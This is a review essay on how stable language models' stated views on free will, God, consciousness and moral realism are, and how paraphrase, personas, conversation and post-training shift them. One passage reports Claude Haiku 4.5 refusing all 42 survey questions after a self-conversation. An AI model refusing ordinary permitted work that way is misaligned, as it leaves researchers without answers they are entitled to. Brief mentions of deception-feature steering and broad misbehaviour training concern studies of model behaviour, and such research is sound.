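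Other recent studies of moral judgement find that paraphrases matter little. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no reliable shift in four models across 262 pairs of prompts, after two judges screened out unsuitable rewrites. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families each gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten out of ten pairs, although with so few pairs each agreement rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Most of this evidence concerns choices, however, and a model would still choose the same side if a paraphrase lowered its credence from 90 to 60 percent.

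*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* instead tracks probabilities in 24 scenarios. In its two repeats, 93.8 and 100 percent of paraphrases kept the probabilities within a margin fixed in advance. Reordering the same evidence affected the probabilities more, which is a reason to vary the order of the arguments in any prompt that lists them.

Models still often answer inconsistently when a question is negated. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models questions of legal interpretation in several forms, such as whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement or with its negation. Changing the form shifted GPT-4's probability for a judgement by as much as 0.56. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered "no" more often under nearly every kind of leading question, including pairs where consistency required opposite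 answers. If a questionnaire asks about moral realism in a positive sentence and about theism in a negative one, the difference in grammar could therefore make the two measured credences differ.

Wording can also affect conclusions about groups of answers, such as whether a shift between languages is peculiar to one model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on a political questionnaire in English and Spanish. On economic questions, only one model showed a robust shift in a particular direction between the two languages with the official wording, but four did when the questionnaire was paraphrased.

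### Steady because it ignores the question

Stated probabilities can be very steady for a bad reason. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence in 11 models. They kept each factual question fixed and varied the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". On two of the question sets, the standard deviation of stated confidence across instructions averaged only 1 or 2 percentage points.

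But stated confidence was almost as steady when the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and compared the confidence scores of answers that differed in meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07 on the same two sets by their sensitivity measure, which is 0 for a method that ignores the answer. It seems to have reflected the difficulty of the question more than the merits of the answer.

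A model that wrote "50%" for every philosophical claim would pass any test that only repeats or rewords the question. Researchers can detect this by including changes that ought to move the number, as Chandak and colleagues did with their reversed cases. Someone measuring a model's credence in free will could add the premise that a scientist remotely controls every human decision, and check whether the credence falls.

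Agreement between identical runs can mislead in a similar way, because some wrong answers recur reliably until something irrelevant is added to the prompt. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) placed an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and measured how far the model's answers shifted. An arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. On arithmetic problems, averaged over 16 models, a randomly chosen right answer was steadier by this measure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 percent of the time. The figure was 86 percent for agreement between identical runs and 84 percent for agreement across paraphrases.

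A paraphrase can even determine whether researchers get a number to analyse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, on one task, a program could read a confidence figure in 94 percent of a small Mistral model's replies when the instructions were reordered, but in only 0.2 percent after a superficial paraphrase.

### When the rewording changes the question

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report in *Incoherent by Design?* that models contradicted themselves in up to 78 percent of comparisons. They wrote four moral scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts reflecting each of three ethical theories: deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person acting. Three fairly small models answered all 36 prompts. Annotators used Gemini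 to help translate the replies into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible or obligatory, and looked for conflicts between replies about the same scenario and theory.

The 78 percent figure comes from the deontological prompts about one scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the results, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent.

Even that lower figure reflects more than sensitivity to wording. In the scenario with the 78 percent figure, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second, so a sensible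 adviser would answer them differently.

The test for consistency was also strict. One of the paper's examples of a conflict pairs a reply that bases the verdict on motives and consequences with one that bases it on weighing honesty against harm, but someone could accept both. And because each prompt received a single reply, we can't tell how many conflicts would have appeared between two runs of the same prompt. Nokhiz and colleagues do show that these models' moral reasoning follows whichever consideration the prompt emphasises. That is a concern for anyone asking for advice, but it is different from holding contradictory views about one question.

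A researcher can find out how much of the variation in answers about free will comes from ambiguity by adding definitions to the question. Suppose the model's answers range from 20 to 95 percent without a definition. With a compatibilist definition they are always close to 90, and with a definition that requires choices to be free of prior causes they are always close to 25. The original spread then came mostly from the model interpreting the term differently each time, and calling it uncertainty about free will would be a mistake. If the answers vary just as much under each definition, ambiguity doesn't explain the spread.

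### Forced choices and "it depends"

Many questionnaires don't offer the answer a philosopher might prefer. The Political Compass Test, which researchers have often given to language models, asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) points out that the test has no neutral option.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews conflicting findings about how a forced choice affects the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for the order and labels of the options and found that models' survey answers then looked close to random. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural patterns when they removed the fixed options. Moore and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent with each other.

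The results may disagree partly because the prompts keep different amounts of structure. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only a Reddit post, with no list of verdicts, the models withheld a verdict in 21 percent of replies, and the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Another model sorted these replies into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed on only 66 percent of a test sample, so some of the apparent changes are probably sorting errors. Chandak and colleagues removed only the instruction to choose and left the two recommendations in the prompt. The models still recommended one of them in 99 percent of replies and were almost as consistent as before. A model may infer from the listed options that it is expected to choose.

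Adding a neutral option can change models' answers substantially. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. The remaining answers were more informative than forced ones. For one large Llama model, allowing neutral answers raised the correlation between its stated ranking of values and its choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to 0.7. Forcing an answer had apparently mixed firm preferences with arbitrary ones. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, so few decisions remained that the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models.

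A model's neutral answer may not be a considered one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions led three models to choose it 34.5 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Unrelated words in the same position had a similar effect. A researcher studying free will could use the same control, offering "it depends" in some runs and a meaningless third option in others. If the model picks the two equally often, its "it depends" answers are weak evidence of a considered view on free will.

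Evidence also suggests that a neutral option leaves the other answers in roughly the same proportion. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that on tests of social bias, adding the option rarely shifted the balance of the remaining answers by more than 5 percentage points. For example, a model might answer "Yes" 70 times and "No" 30 times when forced to choose, but "Yes" 28 times, "No" 12 times and "It depends" 60 times when given the option. The ratio of "Yes" to "No" is the same, but reporting only the 70 percent would leave out the model's most common answer.

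### Dividing up the variation

Once a researcher has several runs of several wordings of several questions, it is possible to estimate how much each source contributes. Write σ²<sub>Q</sub> for the variance between questions, σ²<sub>W</sub> for the variance between wordings of the same question, and σ²<sub>R</sub> for the variance between runs of the same wording. If the researcher averages over *w* wordings with *r* runs each, then

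$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{\sigma^2_Q + \dfrac{\sigma^2_W}{w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_R}{w\,r}}$$

This is the share of the variation in the averaged answers that comes from differences between questions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of repeated queries about brands, uses the same kind of formula to decide which part of a measurement to repeat.

Take some illustrative numbers, on a credence scale from 0 to 1: a variance of 0.04 between questions, 0.02 between wordings and 0.01 between runs. The reliability of a single answer is 0.04/0.07, or 0.57. For 5 wordings with 4 runs each, it is

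$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.02/5 + 0.01/20} = \frac{0.04}{0.0445} \approx 0.90$$

The same 20 answers can be worth much more or much less, depending on how the researcher spends them.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Reliability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.96 |

With one wording, no number of runs could raise the reliability above 0.67, because repetition does not reduce the variance between wordings. Adding wordings reduces the error from both wording and chance, but a few runs of each wording are still needed to estimate the two variances separately. For example, if the averages of 4 runs have a variance of 0.0225 between wordings, chance accounts for 0.01/4 = 0.0025 of that and the wordings account for the remaining 0.02.

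A measure cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. In this example, the limit is 0.76 for single answers and 0.95 for the 20-answer average. A weak correlation between one model's answers and another's may therefore result from using only one prompt per question.

Averaging helps in a similar way with real questionnaires, although they compare models instead of questions. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three personality-type items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5 percent of cases and had a correlation of 0.55. For averages over 35 repeated items, the correlation was 0.915.

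Reliability depends on the questions as well as the method. If the questions were all so contested that the model's credences had a variance of only 0.01, the same 5 wordings and 4 runs would give a reliability of 0.69 instead of 0.90. The error in each credence would still be about 7 percentage points, but the credences would be closer together and so harder to rank. For a single claim such as moral realism, the error is more useful to publish than the reliability.

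The formula also assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ways someone might ask. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by treating its prompts as drawn from a larger collection. If the wordings were five near-copies of one sentence, the credences would vary little between them and the formula would overstate reliability. A wording that adds 10 points to every credence doesn't change the ranking of claims, but a researcher who cares about the levels has to count that shift as error too.

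### A steady average without a single view

Averaging over forms of a question, as Scherrer and colleagues did in their moral survey, produces a steadier number but does not show that the model holds one view across those forms. If a model gives 90 percent to moral realism under three wordings and 15 percent under two others, its average, with enough runs, will be close to 60 percent every time the researcher repeats the measurement with those wordings.

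The reliability formula treats these swings as noise, but they may be the most important thing about the model's answers. If the two low-scoring wordings mention "facts" and the other three mention "truths", the model may be treating them as different claims, and the researcher should report two credences. If the wordings all mean the same thing, the 60 percent average reflects the researcher's choice of wordings as much as it reflects the model. With four high-scoring wordings and one low-scoring one, the average would have been 75 percent.

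## Personas, preceding conversation and post-training

Putting a role sentence or an earlier conversation before a question can change a model's answers much more than rewording the question does. Rewording changes a few words of the model's input, while an earlier conversation can add thousands.

A model's next words depend on everything before them, so "You are a philosopher" works rather like the opening of a story, by making some continuations likelier than others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the process in terms of characters. To predict human writing well, a model in pre-training has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters talk. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and users mostly talk to that one. A simple formula expresses the idea. If *k* ranges over the speakers who might be answering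 question *q* after context *c*, then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P(\text{yes} \mid q, k)$$

Suppose a model is asked whether people have free will. A typical assistant would say yes 70 percent of the time, and a meditation teacher 20 percent. If the context makes the speaker 95 percent likely to be the assistant and 5 percent likely to be the teacher, the probability of "yes" is 0.675. If a long conversation about stillness and unity lowers the assistant's likelihood to 40 percent and raises the teacher's to 60 percent, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.40, although each character would still say yes as often as before.

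### Roles and a worldview survey

Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured how much roles change models' philosophical answers. They gave eight models from six developers a survey of 42 questions with 119 possible positions. The survey follows a scheme by the psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera and covers subjects such as free will, God, the source of morality and the purpose of life. The models answered each question in a separate call, with reasoning switched off and the options reshuffled, and completed the survey ten times in each condition. A position's score is its sampling frequency, the share of those ten runs in which the model chose it.

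The options were sometimes crude. On free will, for example, a model had to choose between "free will is real, at least for some behaviors" and "all behavior is determined", although a compatibilist could accept both.

With no assigned role, all eight models agreed in every run on 53 of the 119 positions. The 53 include positions that every model always rejected, so one shared answer to a question with four options counts as four agreements. For example, the models agreed that human nature is complex and that life is worth affirming. They disagreed most about a few subjects, including whether morality has a source beyond human beings and whether a community's interests should come before an individual's. On average, two runs of the same model gave different answers to a question 13 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for runs of two different models.

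Lopez-Sola and colleagues then assigned four roles, each in a single sentence. "You are an AI agent" and "You are a philosopher" changed the fewest positions. "You are a tax accountant" changed more, and an accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected this last role, so that result covers seven models. The philosopher role may have had little effect because the instructions already described the survey as philosophical. Its clearest effect was to make models more likely to answer that reality has a spiritual dimension.

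The answers that the tax evader role changed most included those on whether moral standards are relative and whether human needs should come first in decisions about nature. The role sentence contains no argument about either subject, so the models seem to have inferred what sort of person evades taxes for a living and answered as that person might. Asking a model to answer as a particular philosopher gives it more information about the person, since the philosopher has published views.

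A longer prompt, of 171 words, had a broader effect. It set out four contemplative principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. More than half of the positions moved, towards determinism, a conscious natural world and the view that truth depends on perspective. These shifts matched the prompt's outlook, so the models may largely have been following the prompt.

### Conversations between two copies of a model

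A conversation can change a model's answers even when nobody assigns it a view. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of a model exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an instruction that they were free to explore any topic. They then asked the model the survey questions with the whole conversation still in its context. Across six models, the largest shifts were towards moral relativism, relative truth, determinism and a conscious natural world, and away from mechanistic explanation. The question about mechanistic explanation asked which kind of explanation is most illuminating, so a model could move away from mechanism without doubting that events have causes.

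The instruction to explore freely did not account for all of this, because the conversations moved more positions than the instruction alone did. Many conversations ended in what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" state, with copies exchanging thanks and short poetic lines about silence. Others did not, such as one in which copies of Grok 4.3 discussed the procedural history of a lawsuit. Both kinds of conversation moved answers towards moral relativism and a conscious natural world, and those that ended in bliss also moved answers away from free will and mechanism. The two kinds came largely from different models, so the effect of the subject is hard to separate from the effect of the model. Each model also took the worldview survey after only one conversation, and a second conversation might have moved its answers differently.

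Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in a fresh context and declined all 42 after its conversation. According to the model, the conversation had established that it had no privileged access to the truth about its own nature, and it would no longer perform certainty on contested questions. Excluding those refusals from the analysis would hide the conversation's main effect.

### Persuasion and reading

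*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between opposing statements before and after a task. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. Other models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political or historical figure online. The table shows the percentage of choices that changed. The persuasion column is for a persuader that supplied relevant facts.

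| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The largest shift from reading was Grok 4's, at 27.2 percent. Persuasion produced far larger shifts than reading, but some of the difference may come from how firmly the models held their views on each subject. The debate and persuasion tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer, and the researchers had picked requests that one model complied with and another refused. The reading and research tasks used 51 political questions. The smallest shifts, such as GPT-5's 1.7 percent after research, could be ordinary variation between runs.

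Geng and colleagues also asked for agreement ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and which kind of persuasion looked strongest depended on the measure. Supplying facts changed 72.7 percent of GPT-5's choices and moved its agreement an average of 29.4 points away from its starting position. Appeals to values changed fewer choices, 60.8 percent, but moved agreement further, by an average of 35.6 points.

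Geng and colleagues tested whether specific information caused the shifts by removing the sentences most relevant to each political question from the texts the models read. After reading conservative texts without the 200 most relevant sentences, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90 percent of cases. It also changed 90 percent of its answers after reading only those 200 sentences. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the texts matters more than particular facts. That is plausible, but either part of the text seems to have been enough to change the answers, so the test does not show that the model ignored the arguments.

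### Turning denials of experience into affirmations

The largest reversals concern consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. After each model replied, they asked it what, if anything, "the direct subjective experience" was at that moment. Another model judged whether the answer reported an experience. For comparison, they asked the same question after a request to write about Roman history, after a request for ideas about consciousness, and with nothing before it. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition.

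Six of the seven models reported experience in no more than 2 percent of trials in any comparison condition. After the self-referential prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported it in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66 percent. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial with no prior text, in 82 percent after Roman history and in 22 percent after the request for ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that mentioning consciousness triggered a disclaimer the model had learned in training.

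Berg and colleagues have evidence against a simple version of the obvious explanation, that the prompt invites a performance. They weakened or strengthened internal features of Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play, then asked the model directly whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96 percent of trials with the features weakened and 16 percent with them strengthened. If the affirmations were deliberate role-play, we would expect the opposite. Berg and colleagues infer that the denials may be the performance, but concede that a model could also reproduce human descriptions of inner life without representing this as role-play.

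Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar prompt on three open models and measured the average probability of "Yes" on 51 questions about consciousness.

| Model | About itself, before | About itself, after | About humans, before | About humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

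The models became more likely to attribute experience to themselves, as Berg and colleagues had found, but the effect was much smaller. Most of it came from a few questions, such as whether the model could attend to its own mental states, which the prompt had just told it to do. Two of the models also became much less sure that humans are conscious, which would be surprising if the prompt had convinced them of their own consciousness. It seems more likely that the prompt confused them and pulled their answers towards the middle.

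Neither study asked for a stated probability, so the results cannot be compared directly with the figures Anthropic reports from its interviews with Claude.

### What post-training changes

Post-training establishes the character that answers when nobody assigns a role, so comparing a model before and after post-training should show which views come from that stage. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B, using the Primals Inventory instead of the longer worldview survey. The inventory's 18 statements measure whether someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing (full of beauty and interest) and alive (purposeful rather than indifferent). Its norms come from 5,171 adults, mostly in the United States.

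The base model scored within the typical human range on good, safe and alive, and just below it on enticing. The post-trained model scored significantly lower on the first three, below the human range, and about the same on enticing. As a group, the eight post-trained models in the main study averaged below the human mean on every scale, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that mean on enticing. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous.

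The comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot show which part of post-training mattered. The inventory also barely covers most philosophical questions. The "alive" scale comes closest, with statements such as "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose", which a theist is more likely to accept than an atheist.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) disabled the internal mechanism behind refusals in three small open models to simulate models without safety training. Belief in God rose slightly, from 4.58 to 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 6, and belief in the supernatural rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Training aimed at one kind of answer can therefore affect others its designers did not consider.

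Models can state different views depending on their post-training. Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with 52 billion parameters consistently endorsed the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness" both before and after fine-tuning. Later models typically deny this, probably because of how their developers trained them, and another developer could have trained for a different answer.

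### Many characters or one default view

One interpretation is that an answer belongs to whichever character the context has made likely. The model would then have no credence in moral realism of its own. The Assistant and the tax evader would have different credences, and the Assistant's would be special only because users encounter that character most often. The alternative is that the model has a default view, which a role or a conversation can temporarily override.

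The readings make different predictions. If answers belong to the character the model is playing, assigning a role should change the model's views in ways that fit the character, even on subjects the prompt never mentions and without any argument. If the model has a default view, signs of that view should persist inside the model while it plays a role, and its usual answers should return when the role ends.

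The tax-evader results fit the first prediction well. There is also good evidence for a default of some kind. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the ordinary Assistant, which lay at one extreme. The models stayed close to that extreme in conversations about coding but drifted away from it in philosophical conversations about AI, so questions about a model's own consciousness, asked late in a conversation about AI, are a poor way to measure the default. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message rather than its earlier position, which suggests that a change of subject could bring the default back.

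Personas may also leave the side a model takes unchanged. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave GPT-4o personas that differed in six respects, including age, social class and country, and had it judge moral dilemmas. The personas changed how much it blamed the person describing the dilemma, but every group of personas still leaned towards blame on average, as GPT-4o did without a persona.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play characters whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle, who thought that the sun goes round the Earth, and used classifiers on the models' internal states to estimate which statements the models represented as true. Prompts and examples changed what the models said but had little effect on those representations. Some kinds of training changed the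 representations more. The largest change came from training that makes a model misbehave across many subjects, and a method for training a character into a model had a smaller effect.

Kaiser and Enderby found something similar for consciousness. When they instructed Qwen3-32B to always answer "Yes", the probability of "Yes" rose to nearly 1, but their most reliable classifier still gave the model's claims to sentience a probability below 0.25. The model appears to have followed the instruction without changing its view.

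On balance, this favours the idea that a model has a default view, rather than a set of characters with equal standing, at least for short role prompts. But the default is also a character shaped by post-training, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character accounts for. A stated credence of 65 percent in moral realism is best described as the credence of the trained assistant under ordinary conditions. The classifier results also may not extend to metaethics, because researchers train these classifiers on statements with known answers. A model may represent the Earth's orbit as settled but have no comparable representation for moral realism, in which case its answer on moral realism might depend entirely on the role.

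### When a shift is reasonable

On either reading, the model's credence may have shifted in response to a good argument. Credences should respond to good arguments, so the size of a shift alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

A role sentence gives no reason to change one's mind about determinism, so a shift after it cannot be a response to evidence. A debate can supply reasons, although a model that has read most of the published philosophy should already have taken the familiar ones into account. There is also a formal constraint. If *H* is a claim and *e* ranges over the texts a reader might be given next, the rules of probability require that

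$$P(H) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e)$$

A reader's credence before reading a text must equal the average of the credences the reader expects to have afterwards. Suppose a model has a credence of 50 percent in moral realism and is told that the next text will defend it. A surprisingly good defence might raise the credence to 60 percent, and a surprisingly weak one might lower it to 40 percent. If every defence raises it to 70 percent, the model is increasing its credence merely because the text argues for realism.

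Geng and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, in which reading consistently moved models towards the politics of the text. The result isn't conclusive, because a long book can contain facts new to the model, and no reader can foresee every argument. But a reader can foresee that a one-sided book will favour its own side, and should discount it accordingly.

Researchers could separate the effect of a conversation's arguments from the effect of the character it establishes by showing a model the arguments alone. Suppose a model's stated credence in determinism is 40 percent in a fresh context and 70 percent after a long dialogue with a copy of itself. A second model lists every argument from the dialogue in neutral prose, and the first model reads only that list in a new conversation. A credence of 65 percent would suggest that the arguments caused most of the increase, whereas 42 percent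 would point to the dialogue's tone, its length or the character it had established. Asking for the model's credence after an equally long conversation about cooking would show how much of the increase was due to length.

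## Comparing models' own answers with the PhilPapers Survey

A model's default answers are easier to interpret next to people's answers to the same questions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a worldview survey to eight models, but nobody has collected human results for it, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the models' views are unusual. Researchers who want to compare models with people have mostly used the PhilPapers Survey.

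### Who answered and how

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited to take the 2020 survey completed it (23 percent). Most of those invited taught in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. The rest worked elsewhere but published in English. More than half of the respondents (1,004) worked in the United States, and 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking departments.

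The survey had 100 questions. Every respondent received the 40 main questions and a random ten of the other 60, and could choose to answer the rest. Respondents could accept a position or lean towards it. They could also judge each position separately, write in an alternative, or say that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear to answer. The published percentages combine "accept" with "lean towards" and count anyone who endorsed two positions under both. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough.

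| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other |
|---|---|---|
| God | Atheism 66.9%, theism 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59.2%, libertarianism 18.8%, no free will 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism 62.1%, moral anti-realism 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5% | 22.7% |

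On the last question, functionalists define a mental state by what it does, and identity theorists equate it with a brain state. Panpsychists think consciousness is widespread in nature, and eliminativists deny that it exists as people usually conceive of it. About 1,000 philosophers answered this question, which was one of the survey's additional questions.

The "other" column affects any comparison with a model that had to pick a side. Atheism was the answer of 67 percent of all respondents, but of about 78 percent of those who chose either theism or atheism. The survey's age is probably a smaller problem, because among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, relative support for most positions changed by less than 2 percentage points.

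### Why a share of philosophers is not a credence

The 62 percent for moral realism is the share of philosophers who accept or lean towards it, which can differ from their average credence. If every philosopher had a credence of 0.6 in moral realism, all of them would lean towards it and the survey result would be 100 percent. If 60 percent were certain that it is true and the rest were certain that it is false, the result would be 60 percent. The average credence would be 0.6 in both cases.

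If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the credence of philosopher *i*, *N* is the number of philosophers, and the bold **1** counts 1 for each philosopher who meets the condition and 0 for everyone else, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i > 0.5], \qquad \text{average credence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

The share of philosophers who accept a view only narrows the profession's average credence in it to a range. The average is lowest when supporters are barely above 50 percent and everyone else is at 0, which gives half the share. It is highest when supporters are certain and everyone else is at 50 percent, which gives half the share plus 50 points. For moral realism, which 62 percent accept, the average could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent. A model that states 40 percent could be close to the average, and so could one that states 75 percent.

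The difference is just as important for claims that few people accept. In 2020, 3.4 percent of philosophers accepted that some current AI systems were conscious, and 82.4 percent rejected it. Next to these figures, the 15–20 percent probability that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to its own consciousness looks very high. But suppose the philosophers who rejected the claim had an average credence of 0.10, those who accepted it 0.80, and the remaining 14.2 percent 0.35. The average for the whole group would be 0.16. (The philosophers were also judging the systems of 2020, so the two figures concern different things.)

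The cleanest solution is to ask philosophers for probabilities, using the same wording that the models get. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) comes close to this. It draws on an earlier survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with statements about science from 0 to 100 percent, and has models rate the same statements. However, the models were role-playing as the human participants rather than answering for themselves. Agreement ratings are also not exactly probabilities, since 50 percent could mean that a statement is half right.

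It would be simpler to give models the survey's own options, including "lean towards" and the different kinds of "other". One model's answer would then be comparable with one philosopher's. For instance, a model that leans towards compatibilism is on the same side as 59 percent of respondents. However, 100 runs of that model would not be comparable with answers from 100 philosophers.

A model might also report what it expects most philosophers to think rather than its own view. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models both whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed in about 10 percent of cases, and on one statement they differed for 19 of 35 models. The same pair of questions would work for statements about free will or God.

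### The tests so far

In *What does AI believe in?*, Smirnov describes putting the 30 questions of the 2009 survey to four OpenAI models in December 2022. The strongest was text-davinci-003. Smirnov listed the possible stances on each subject and asked which was "more persuasive", or, if a model declined to choose, which was "more rationally justified". Asking which stance has the better case is close to asking what the model believes, but not the same.

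Smirnov had to reword one question, which was about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences, and philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. The models did not recognise the subject until Smirnov added the word "philosophical". With that word, text-davinci-003's choice of the more persuasive view changed from "metaphysically possible" to "inconceivable", at the opposite end of the list. The philosophers' most popular answer, that zombies are conceivable but not possible, is between those two.

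Smirnov reports that text-davinci-003 matched the philosophers on 16 of 30 questions (53 percent). The figure rises to 90 percent if questions also count as matches when either party gave no clear answer, but this rule rewards a model for not answering. The 16 matches probably include questions on which neither the philosophers nor the model had a clear view, because the paper names only ten on which both took the same side. It names three on which they took different sides, and ten agreements out of 13 is still better than random guessing, which would produce between five and six.

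The January 2025 forum post *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey* covers the 40 main questions of the newer survey. Its author tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. The prompt asked how they would answer "if you had opinions", which lets a model choose an answer without claiming to have opinions. All five chose atheism, compatibilism, physicalism and moral realism. Text-davinci-003 had taken no side on God or meta-ethics, but the change of prompt may explain part of the difference.

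The five models agreed on 24 of the 40 questions, if hedged answers such as "leaning towards" are counted. Going by the survey's percentages, five philosophers picked at random would agree on about three. In all 24 cases, the models' shared answer was the most popular position among philosophers, sometimes by a tiny margin. For example, all five models said that the meaning of life is subjective, which philosophers preferred to an objective meaning by 33 to 32 percent. All five also chose internalism about moral motivation, the view that moral judgements motivate people by themselves. Philosophers favoured it by 41 to 39 percent.

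The other questions did not follow this pattern. On five of them, four of the five models took a side that fewer philosophers favour. For instance, most of the models answered that laws of nature merely describe regularities, a view held by 31 percent of philosophers, while 54 percent hold the alternative. Another example is Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Four models chose the closed box alone, while philosophers favour taking both by 39 to 31 percent. The models disagreed most about normative ethics, where their answers included deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics and a mixture.

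These are single choices, so even unanimous answers can hide large differences in credence.

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of frontier models and found a similar pattern. *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the university's summary of his work, quotes his conclusion that the models "tend to compress the disagreement space", often agreeing with one another where philosophers are divided. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having different outlooks. The summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how strong the effect was.

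Freeborn also found differences between the models and the philosophers. The models treated reasons as the most fundamental normative concept, whereas 37 percent of philosophers chose value and 25 percent chose reasons. The models also mostly preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. Philosophers are almost evenly split on this question, with 48 percent saying that eating meat is permissible and about 45 percent favouring one of the two alternatives.

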